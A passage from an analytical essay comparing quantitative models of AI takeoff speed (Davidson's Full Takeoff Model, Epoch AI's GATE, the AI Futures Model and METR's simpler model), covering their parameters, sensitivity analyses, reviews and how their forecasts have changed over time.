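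There is little evidence for any particular σ in AI research. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, and on the share of national income that goes to computers. That share fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect when tasks are complements. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from GATE, where Epoch AI uses a constant for how human and AI labour complement each other but acknowledges that the real pattern is richer and will change over time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, come closer to AI research by using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour replaces research compute. Their estimate is 2.58, meaning easy replacement, when they count all research compute, but about zero when they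 assume that experiments must grow with the largest models.

The speed of automation explains more of the disagreement than the choice of σ does. With σ = 0.3, Tadepalli's capability return would still be about 1.9. But Jones and Tonetti define the automation rate as the speed at which the human share of tasks shrinks, the same quantity Tadepalli estimates from time horizons. Their rate is 1.7% a year in the calibration to private business and 4% in the calibration based on computers. Tadepalli's software-only rate is about 116% a year in logarithmic terms, so the human share falls by roughly two thirds every year. Going from 50% to 95% automated would take two years at that rate and 58 years at 4%.

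The two estimates concern different work. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, while much of the economy involves physical tasks or personal contact, so research could well be automated much faster. Neither rate is firmly measured. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated. When they halve the resulting automation rate for private business, their estimate of how much faster machine productivity grows than human productivity drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

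Some replies to the weak-links argument accept the model but dispute the pace. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of 30% or more in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it forecasts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links.

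Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. If full automation is possible, they find it hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth. But they take seriously the objection that the hardest tasks may need far more compute and data than the easiest. AI would then automate the last tasks long after the first, and the gains would come too gradually to cause explosive growth.

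## Running the compute-centric models: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE

Tadepalli's model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, so any acceleration in it comes from better AI. Real developers also buy more chips and hire more people, and the effect of a surge in spending can look much like feedback from better AI. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from his 2023 report, and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) are larger simulations that include this spending. In both, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute. Shares in this section refer to the whole economy unless the text names AI research.

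### From a training requirement to a takeoff

Davidson starts by estimating the compute needed to train AI at two levels of ability. His best guess is 10^36 operations for AI that can do all cognitive tasks and 10^32 for AI that can do 20% of them. A formula gives the requirements for other percentages. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the distance from 1% to 20%, counted in factors of ten, is half the distance from 20% to 100%, so his best guess for AI that can do 1% of tasks is 10^30 operations. The largest training run when he wrote used about 3 × 10^24. A task counts as automated only if there is also enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

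The effective compute in the largest training run is the money spent on it, times the compute each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the software. Davidson sets the growth of human spending by hand. At first, spending on hardware research grows by about 4% a year and labour for software research by about 20%. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" to AI's value, and these rates rise to 17% and 25%. Worldwide spending on chips then doubles about every three years, and developers use a growing fraction of those chips for the largest training run, up to a cap.

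An idea production function like the one in the simplest feedback model converts research spending into progress. Each doubling of cumulative software research gives about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative hardware research gives about five. Both returns shrink as the technology nears its physical limits.

Davidson estimates that, without any help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer raise their share of the chips. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. A more careful simulation, also without AI's help, gives about twelve.

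The model then lets AI take over tasks in software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. Automated research improves software and chips, and automated production raises world output and the training budget. Both make the next training run larger, which lets AI automate more tasks. This feedback loop is slowed by bottlenecks between tasks, the limited supply of machinery and, in software research, limited compute for experiments. With the loop included, the best-guess takeoff takes about five years.

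Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each parameter from the range between its conservative and aggressive values. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the median run reaches full automation in 2043, and the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years. A tenth of the takeoffs last less than 0.8 years and a tenth last more than 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, so the published results vary a little between versions. The best-guess run reaches full automation in 2044, or about five years earlier if developers can have AI think longer on each problem instead of training a larger model.

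Those dates rest on inputs from 2022 and 2023. A later rerun with newer inputs moved full automation from about 2040 to around 2030. In the interactive version of the model, effective compute in the largest run grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured growth of about twelvefold. Correcting this growth rate alone brought full automation forward to late 2034.

The rerun also assumed that AI in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. With both changes, full automation came in 2027 or 2028 in the central setting, in 2026 in the aggressive one and in 2035 in the conservative one. The aggressive run has already failed, since 2026 is nearly over. The central run also has a weakness, because it treats 2.5% of AI research tasks as 2.5% of tasks in the whole economy. If research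 is easier to automate than other work, as Davidson expects, the economy-wide share in late 2024 was below 2.5%, and full automation is further off than the rerun suggests.

### What lengthens or shortens the takeoff

To find out which assumptions matter most, Davidson moved each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement for full automation affects the length of takeoff most, followed by the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Next he ranks, in order, the loss from having many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy, bottlenecks between tasks, and the scope for replacing training with longer thinking. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the model's website, describes the sensitivity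 analysis there as "superficial". Moving one parameter at a time also misses the effects of combinations, such as a small gap together with fast growth in spending.

The top two parameters are also the hardest to measure. Researchers can estimate the returns to software research from noisy past data, but nobody has trained an AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, let alone all of them.

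Davidson's conservative, best-guess and aggressive settings differ in many parameters at once. The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation in his "medium" scenario. For the last column, he reran the same settings without the speed-up from AI automation.

| Setting | Economy's cognitive tasks | Software and hardware research tasks | Economy's cognitive tasks, without the speed-up from AI |
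|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Best guess | 5.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Conservative | 27.0 | 32.3 | 46.5 |

In the best-guess run, AI can automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks around 2039 and all of them in 2044. The conservative and aggressive durations each start when their own run reaches 20%, so the durations alone don't give the calendar date when the runs diverge.

### Are the settings matched?

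The conservative takeoff lasts about 50 times as long as the aggressive one without the speed-up from AI, and nearly 70 times as long with it. The speed-up shortens every takeoff but adds little to the difference between the settings. Almost all of that difference comes from how much more compute the last 80% of tasks need and how fast human investment and research increase the supply of compute.

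Some of the difference comes from calibration, because the settings use different estimates of present conditions. For example, they use different returns to software research, so the same research spending produces different rates of software progress. Better measurements could settle that before any takeoff begins. Davidson's central figure was deliberately cautious. He assumed that the efficiency of software for training AGI would double every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

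The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about the future, such as the size of the gap and how fast spending grows after the world wakes up. The published durations don't show how much comes from these assumptions and how much from calibration. But calibration errors can be large. In the rerun, replacing outdated growth rates alone moved full automation by about six years, which is longer than the whole best-guess takeoff.

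Davidson matched the 10,000 runs to the present in one respect, by redrawing parameters whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This reduced the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. It also rules out some slow takeoffs if full automation is near, because the 1% threshold lies one and a half gaps below full automation, counted in factors of ten. If full automation requires 10^36 FLOP and the largest run so far used 3 × 10^24, the gap can be at most about 7.7 factors of ten. If it requires 10^31 FLOP, the gap can be at most 4.3 factors of ten.

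The rule removes runs with too much automation today but keeps runs with hardly any, and it doesn't test whether a run reproduces recent growth in compute or software.

Even if a model matched today's automated share, very different futures would remain possible. Suppose that AI can automate 20% of tasks when the largest training run reaches 10^32 operations. Full automation could require 10^36, as in Davidson's best guess, or 10^33. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, Davidson's average without AI's help, full automation would take another eight years in the first case and two in the second. At the 20% mark, the automated share and the compute would be the same in both cases.

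The two runs would still differ on the way to 20%. In the model, the slower run goes from 1% to 20% over two orders of magnitude of compute, and the faster run over half an order of magnitude. An observer who trusted the model could double that first stretch to get the distance left, but the ratio is built into the formula. Davidson thinks the first stretch is probably at least as long as the second. He set it to half the second because a longer first stretch would often have implied that AI could already do more than 1% of tasks when it plainly couldn't.

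When the feedback becomes visible also depends on how much AI contributes to progress at each level of automation. Davidson calculates this for a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, in which effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. AI contributes more than rising human investment to software and hardware progress only after it can do about 25% of the research tasks. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Bottlenecks raise both figures. So if two runs have the same human investment and automate work at the same pace, any difference in feedback will be hard to see in the growth of training runs while AI does only a small part of the research.

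### GATE

In Epoch AI's GATE, a planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. One of the model's three modules, the compute module, turns investment into effective compute. Better chip designs improve only new chips, while better software also improves chips already installed. Expanding capacity quickly costs extra, and physical limits eventually stop progress.

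The automation module takes the compute used to train and run models and calculates the share of labour tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" for each task. Users choose whether workers displaced by AI move to the remaining tasks or stop working. The growth module combines digital workers with human labour, capital and natural resources to produce output, and the planner reinvests part of it. Epoch describes an economy-wide loop in which AI raises output and higher output pays for more chips and research. Davidson's model has a similar loop, but its AI also does research tasks directly.

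Epoch assumes that enough compute and innovation can automate every task and, according to one reviewer, that software efficiency doubles about every 16 months. Epoch found that even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows roughly 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. The gains come over about a decade, and growth accelerates most at high levels of automation.

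Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when Epoch published GATE. With the default parameters, GATE's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch calls this unrealistic. It is about 100 times the share that the real world was spending, so the default run does not match the present. GATE also leaves out productivity growth from technologies other than AI, one of the main sources of today's growth.

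Epoch recommends using GATE's results to understand general dynamics and doesn't present them as its own forecasts. It warns in the documentation that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and suggests changing parameters slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. A small gap between two GATE runs could therefore be a numerical error rather than a real difference in the model's predictions.

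### Why spending and output can move early

GATE's planner invests early because it can foresee what automation will be worth. If full automation would double a world output of $100 trillion, getting it a year sooner would be worth about $100 trillion before discounting. Spending many trillions now therefore makes sense even if AI earns almost nothing for several years. The planner also starts early because building slowly is cheaper than building in a rush. As a result, investment rises before AI automates much work. At first, output changes mainly in its composition, as resources move from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centres.

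Inside GATE, investment could separate slow from fast settings before automation does, because the planner is told the setting and invests accordingly. Real investors have to guess whether the last tasks will need ten times more compute or a hundred million times more. Epoch offers an optional add-on in which investors are uncertain about how compute translates into automation and revise their beliefs as results come in. Their spending then depends largely on evidence that everyone else can see, so it would reveal the setting earlier only if investors knew something outsiders didn't, for example from tests inside AI companies.

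In the Full Takeoff Model, investment speeds up when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, well before the 20% at which Davidson starts timing the takeoff. An early investment boom can therefore point to a slower takeoff. For a given amount of compute needed to train AI that can automate every task, a wider gap between that requirement and the requirement for 20% means that AI reaches 6% with less compute. Spending then rises sooner and full automation comes earlier, but the stretch from 20% to 100% takes longer. With a full automation requirement of 10^36 operations and a gap of 10,000, AI reaches 6% before training runs reach 10^32 operations. With a gap of 100, it can't automate even 1% until they reach 10^33. The run with the faster takeoff would have less automation and less investment for years, and would reach full automation later.

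World output growth can also rise early in Davidson's model, because effective compute grows so fast that automating even a small share of tasks has a large effect. In the simplified version, AI's contribution to economic growth is about half the automated share of cognitive tasks times the growth rate of effective compute. If AI does 10% of cognitive tasks and effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, AI adds five percentage points to growth, more than the world economy's current growth rate.

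In the 10,000 runs, the median doubling time of world output falls from 21 years to 8.4 between ten and five years before full automation. Most runs are still below 20% automation five years before full automation, since the median takeoff from 20% to full automation lasts 2.9 years. The median doubling time of software efficiency falls only from 2.9 years to 2.4 over the same period. Two years before full automation it is 1.2 years, and one year before it is 0.2.

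Output would be a worse early signal than those figures suggest. The model has no delay between developing AI and using it, and Davidson says this probably makes its growth rates too high. He also warns that economic signs may appear long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. The comparisons count years back from full automation, a date that nobody living through the takeoff would know. Faster growth in output also depends on the automated share multiplied by the growth of compute, so a large share with slow compute growth can produce the same acceleration as a small share with fast compute growth.

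Some fast runs also give very little economic warning. By Christiano's test, 74% of Davidson's runs with a median training requirement of 10^36 count as slow, but only 49% of those with a median of 10^31 do. In the remaining runs, people who waited for a few years of unusually strong growth before preparing for a fast takeoff would prepare too late.

### The reviews of GATE

Epoch AI asked outside researchers to review GATE and published the reviews. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most serious objection, in *Comments from Ryan*. He questioned how GATE handles falling returns to software research near the limits, AI that becomes a better researcher as training runs grow, and AI that speeds up chip factory construction. As far as he could tell, GATE's assumptions amount to "ignoring superhuman performance" in speed or quality. He also found no account of how much compute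 research experiments use, though he believed they use more than training or useful deployment.

When Greenblatt tried the online version of GATE, the takeoff in its 95th-percentile run was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and he couldn't tell which parameters caused the difference. He suspected that no parameter settings would reproduce his view. If he is right, the fast end of GATE's range is still slow by the standards of people who expect a fast takeoff, and we would learn little about their scenario from evidence against it. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review, skipped or skimmed some sections, and had trouble with the website, where one of his simulations never finished. He thought GATE models the step from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier work.

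The economist Ben Golub was far more positive. In the review that Epoch AI published, he recommended publication and praised the treatment of hardware, software and physical limits. His main objection was to the fixed elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and AI work, a relationship he expects to change as AI improves. AI that at first does routine tasks, making experienced staff more valuable, might later supervise or replace those staff. He wrote that many of the qualitative results might not hold after such a change. This weakens any attempt to match a run to the present, because a σ that fits today's mix of work could be wrong by the time the runs diverge.

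Golub's other main criticism bears on using investment as a signal of takeoff speed. GATE solves for the planner's choice, which matches what markets would do only under strong conditions. Companies may invest less than the planner because they don't capture all the benefits of their research. But they may also invest more, because they are competing for a market that one firm may dominate and don't bear all the risks that AI creates. Actual spending could therefore be above or below GATE's path for reasons unrelated to takeoff speed. Golub also wanted a clearer account of how larger models can need less compute per task when they usually cost more per word to run, and of the new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones.

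In its announcement of GATE, Epoch thanked both reviewers but didn't answer their objections point by point. It acknowledged some of the same limitations, promised to work on the most important ones, and said it would examine how robust the model's dynamics are.

### Where the published runs part

Neither model has a published pair of slow and fast runs fitted to the same recent data, so no published run gives a date of visible divergence in the strict sense. The table lists the closest available comparisons. The years for the two sets of 10,000 runs are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting the median takeoff length from the median date of full automation.

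| Model | Runs compared | Year when they visibly part | Economy-wide automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | Conservative and aggressive settings | No common date; takeoffs of 27 and 0.4 years, each timed from the run's own 20% mark | Below 20%, if the settings differ in how much compute 20% requires |
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | 10,000 runs each, with median training requirements of 10^36 and 10^31 | By about 2032 | 20% with the lower requirement; the higher one reaches 20% around 2040 |
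| Full Takeoff Model, later rerun | Conservative and aggressive settings | At the start, in late 2024 | Not stated; the settings differ in the share of AI research tasks already automated |
| GATE, 2025 | Default run and actual spending | First year of the simulation | Little or none; investment parts from reality before automation does |
| Either model | Slow and fast settings matched to the same recent data | No published run | No published run |

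## Running the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, starts from a benchmark trend, whereas Davidson's model and GATE start from an estimate of the compute needed for full automation. It also splits AI research into two skills, which AI acquires at different times. Coding means building and running experiments, and research taste means choosing them and learning from the results. Two of the group's researchers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, each run the model with their own settings and publish both sets of results.

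In the model, the coding settings mostly determine when AI automates coding, and the research taste settings mostly determine how fast AI improves afterwards. Two runs that differ only in research taste can look almost the same until AI has taken over the coding, which limits what we can learn from early data.

### From coding to superintelligence

The same loop runs through the whole simulation. Human coders and AI supply coding labour, which combines with computing power to produce experiments. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the project's research taste. This effort makes software more efficient, though each gain takes more effort than the last. More efficient software and more chips raise effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste.

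In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success against effective compute instead of calendar time, because compute and staff can't keep growing at today's rates. The modeller then chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, which fixes the effective compute required. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI can do every coding task once compute is high enough. If it levelled off at 100%, people would always have some coding tasks left to do, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic.

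In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. Faster coding helps less and less, because experiments also need computing power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold in the model. Better taste doesn't run into that limit so soon, because a project with five times the taste gets five times as much out of the same experiments. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it becomes an Automated Coder, or if its taste improves quickly after that.

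In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. Some runs go from full automation of research to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence does not arrive until more computing power is available. The table lists the milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the leading AI project's whole coding staff, using 5% of the project's compute |
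| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, with taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

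The model simulates research ability, then converts it into general ability using what the AI Futures Project calls a very rough translation. Its dates for TED-AI and superintelligence are therefore less reliable than the research feedback dynamics it simulates.

### What decides when the Automated Coder arrives

The most influential setting before the Automated Coder is how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. At a value of 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. At 0.9, each doubling takes a 10% smaller increase than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute.

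These two settings can match today's pace and still lead to very different dates. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the horizon now doubles every four months. After a year, the horizon has doubled 3 times in the constant run and 3.4 times in the other, so the horizons differ by about 30%. The difference reaches a factor of two after 17 months and more than six after two years. After 40 months, the horizon is about a thousand times today's in the constant run and infinite in the other.

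Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reports that this parameter could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He thinks researchers have defined the time horizon too loosely to estimate the parameter precisely. In Kokotajlo's own test, with his December 2025 settings, replacing the shrinking doublings with constant ones delayed the Automated Coder by only five years, to 2034. But if the horizon doubles about every four months, as it had been doing recently, even constant doublings gave 2030. An error in the estimate of the current pace can therefore hide much of the difference between the two curves.

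Lifland's main argument that each doubling will take less time than the last is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches. He also thinks that an AI able to do hundred-year tasks would need few extra skills to do five-hundred-year ones, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many. He set the parameter mainly from intuitions like these and gave some weight to how well the curve fits past data. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate.

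The recent speed-up in the trend doesn't settle the matter either. Horizons have doubled faster since 2024, as they would if each doubling took less time than the last, but in December Kokotajlo leaned towards another explanation. Other benchmarks sped up too, and in 2024 companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, companies can't keep expanding it at the same pace, and horizon growth should fall back towards its long-run rate.

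The other large uncertainty is the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. After the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared, Lifland answered a reader's question by replacing Kokotajlo's settings with his own, one at a time. Kokotajlo's median for the required horizon was one year and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed this difference partly to the reliability each of them demands, and partly to how they count time for work that many people do in parallel.

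With Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrived in June 2028. Replacing his four-month doubling time with Lifland's 4.5 months moved it to October 2028, and adopting Lifland's required horizon as well moved it to December 2029. That is one month later than with Lifland's full set of parameters, so these two parameters account for nearly all of the disagreement. Lifland's required horizon is 125 times as long as Kokotajlo's, which takes about seven more doublings, or 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. It added only 14 months in the model because the later doublings are much shorter.

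Neither of these numbers describes research taste. If we learned that Lifland is right about the required horizon, we would expect the Automated Coder to arrive later, but we would have no direct evidence about what comes after it.

### The taste-only singularity

After full automation, the parameters that matter most are how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, better taste makes each doubling of research uplift faster than the one before, even with compute and coding held fixed.

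The equation is the simplest feedback model with taste in place of labour. Let S be software efficiency. For every doubling of S, taste doubles m times, and each doubling of S takes β doublings of cumulative research effort. Then

dS/dt = cS^(1−β+m)

and progress accelerates if m is greater than β. One doubling of research uplift takes 1/m doublings of S, so each takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. The ratio m/β plays the same part as r did in the simplest model.

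In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. That makes m/β about 0.79 and b about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38% of the December 2025 simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* takeoff model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

Suppose a fast run with b = 0.7 and a slow run with b = 1.2 have the same first doubling time. After 2.2 times that period, the fast run has completed three doublings and the slow run two, so research is going twice as fast in the fast run. After 3.3 times that period, research uplift in the fast run becomes infinite, while the slow run still hasn't finished its third doubling. This calculation leaves out limits to intelligence, as the AI Futures Project does when it estimates b.

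The project estimates m from the gap in taste between the median and the best researcher at an AI company, and from how fast AI will move through that human range. Lifland's median estimate of the gap was 3.7, meaning that the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each chosen experiment as the median researcher. The evidence for the gap comes mostly from surveys. The project estimates the speed from how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures, though research taste may behave differently from those skills. To set β, the modellers start the simulation in the 2010s and use the historical path of AI progress.

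### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's results

With Lifland's settings, 26% of the December runs go from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Only 38% of runs have a taste-only singularity, so some of the takeoffs within three years happen without one, driven by growth in computing power and further gains from automated coding.

Lifland adjusted the model's output to get his own forecast, raising the 26% to 30% and the 43% to 60%. The model leaves out automated chip research, automated chip production and automation of the wider economy, which he thinks could matter a great deal in a takeoff of more than a year. Projects with abundant AI labour could also move to research that needs less computing power. He expects unknown errors in the model to make takeoff slower on average, but judged the reasons for a faster one to be stronger. He moved the median for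 the Automated Coder later, from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible modelling mistakes and shortages of training data.

Kokotajlo's settings give a faster takeoff than Lifland's. In the April 2026 comparison, Kokotajlo's median for how quickly AI gains research taste was 3.0 in the model's units, against Lifland's 2.1. Lifland calls this by far the most important parameter for takeoff. With Kokotajlo's settings, going from Automated Coder to superintelligence took one year. When Lifland changed only the taste parameter to his own value, it took 1.75 years. Kokotajlo also shifts some probability from the slow end of the model's range to the fast end. In December, he kept the model's median for the Automated Coder but widened the range in both directions. He trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timing, and thinks that at this stage, disputes about how to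 model takeoff matter more than evidence about particular parameters.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's gives a misleading takeoff length. In the AXRP interview, before the April update, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median time between them was about 1.25 years. The time until the Automated Coder and the time from it to TED-AI both have long tails of late outcomes, which make the median of their sum later than the sum of their medians.

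### Early arrival as evidence of speed

In the model, runs that reach automated coding early tend to have fast takeoffs. The AI Futures Project calculated this for the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Among Lifland's runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all his runs. Reaching that milestone in 2027 would raise the odds of such a fast takeoff by a factor of about 2.6, though most of the early runs are still slower than that.

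Lifland attributes this to an uncertainty that affects both periods, namely how much capability AI developers get for each unit of research and compute. If AI reaches full coding automation within a year, it evidently didn't need much more of either, and the distance from there to superintelligence is probably short too. Some parameters also strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder. The arrival date is therefore useful for predicting the later period, even though the taste parameters have had little effect by then.

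The connection between an early Automated Coder and a fast takeoff is partly an assumption, because the modellers specified that the parameters for progress in coding and in research taste vary together. An early Automated Coder would be weaker evidence for a fast takeoff if AI could master coding while its research taste stayed poor.

Kokotajlo doubts that the connection holds. He argues that if the Automated Coder arrives late, developers will already have vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to cross the threshold will probably use it inefficiently. Developers would then have large efficiency gains to make and plenty of compute for making them, so a late takeoff could be extremely fast. In Davidson's model, late takeoffs tend to be slower because the supply of compute has less room to grow, whereas Kokotajlo's argument is about how much compute developers have already accumulated.

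A deliberate slowdown would also weaken the inference. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies hold development back, the Automated Coder could arrive late for reasons unrelated to how fast taste improves.

### How the forecasts changed

*AI 2027* came with two separate models in April 2025. The timelines model extrapolated time horizons to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. This is an AI workforce as productive as 30 times the project's number of coders, each as good as its best coder and working 30 times faster. The takeoff model estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by the AI's research uplift. In an example Lifland gave from memory on the podcast, a step that would take people three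 years takes three fifths of a year with a fivefold uplift. The model held computing power constant after the superhuman coder.

With median parameters, the old timelines model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon doubling times shrink and in September 2028 if they stay constant. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later. The AI Futures Project traced the five-year difference to four changes. New parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about a year. A smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder added the other two.

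Part of that last correction concerned diminishing returns. The old model assumed that a twofold research uplift would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, although improvements get harder to find. Lifland's extreme example is an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold but would make very little progress near the limits of software efficiency. The old model also overestimated the uplift from AI at intermediate levels, partly because of a bug. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the critic titotal with pointing out problems in the forecast.

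The new model's median takeoff is slower than the old model's, mostly because the project now expects AI to gain research taste more slowly. Still, 38% of the new model's runs are at least as fast as the old model's median. The new model also gives very slow takeoffs a lower probability, because growth in computing power keeps progress going in runs where the feedback from taste is weak.

In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's revised time-horizon measurements and added new models, which had stayed on the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from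 late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Almost all of these changes concern the period before the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo made only minor changes to his takeoff parameters.

The August 2026 update added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

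The predicted date depends heavily on today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and the average in an Anthropic staff survey was 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 today gives a date of about spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives about autumn 2027. Raising the uplift at the Automated Coder from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months.

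The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers. The project assumes revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year and expects that growth to slow.

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose the inputs. The team acknowledges that it may have favoured its existing views without noticing, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters. A reader objected that a large speed-up doesn't show that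 AI could do the work without people. If one essential task still needed people, uplift could be high even though a project without human coders would stop.

Two other August changes affect the comparison of slow and fast settings. The model now simulates the time it takes to train a new AI system on improved algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely, as the deployment delay does in the simplest feedback model. The modellers also stopped approximating today's progress as what human researchers would achieve alone. If AI already speeds up software research, effective compute is growing faster than the old calibration implied, and each horizon doubling takes more of it. The old version in effect counted AI's present contribution twice and predicted too early a date.

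Some August changes pointed to a faster takeoff. Early results from P-Zero Research, which is preparing an evaluation of research taste, led Lifland to raise his taste rate from 2.1 to 2.3 and the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own settings for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35. In many of his runs, he capped the length of takeoff to account for automated hardware research. But he also set a six-month minimum with 25% probability, to account for unknown steps that AI can't speed up. Overall, the project's dates for the Automated Coder became slightly earlier.

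### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see why two runs differ. Kwa built a model with eight. Its two equations are

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f/(1−f) = (CS/E½)^v

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is software efficiency, f is the automated share of AI research, and E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks. Automation multiplies the human labour on each remaining task by 1/(1−f), which is the ceiling in Tadepalli's model at σ = 0. The exponent v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

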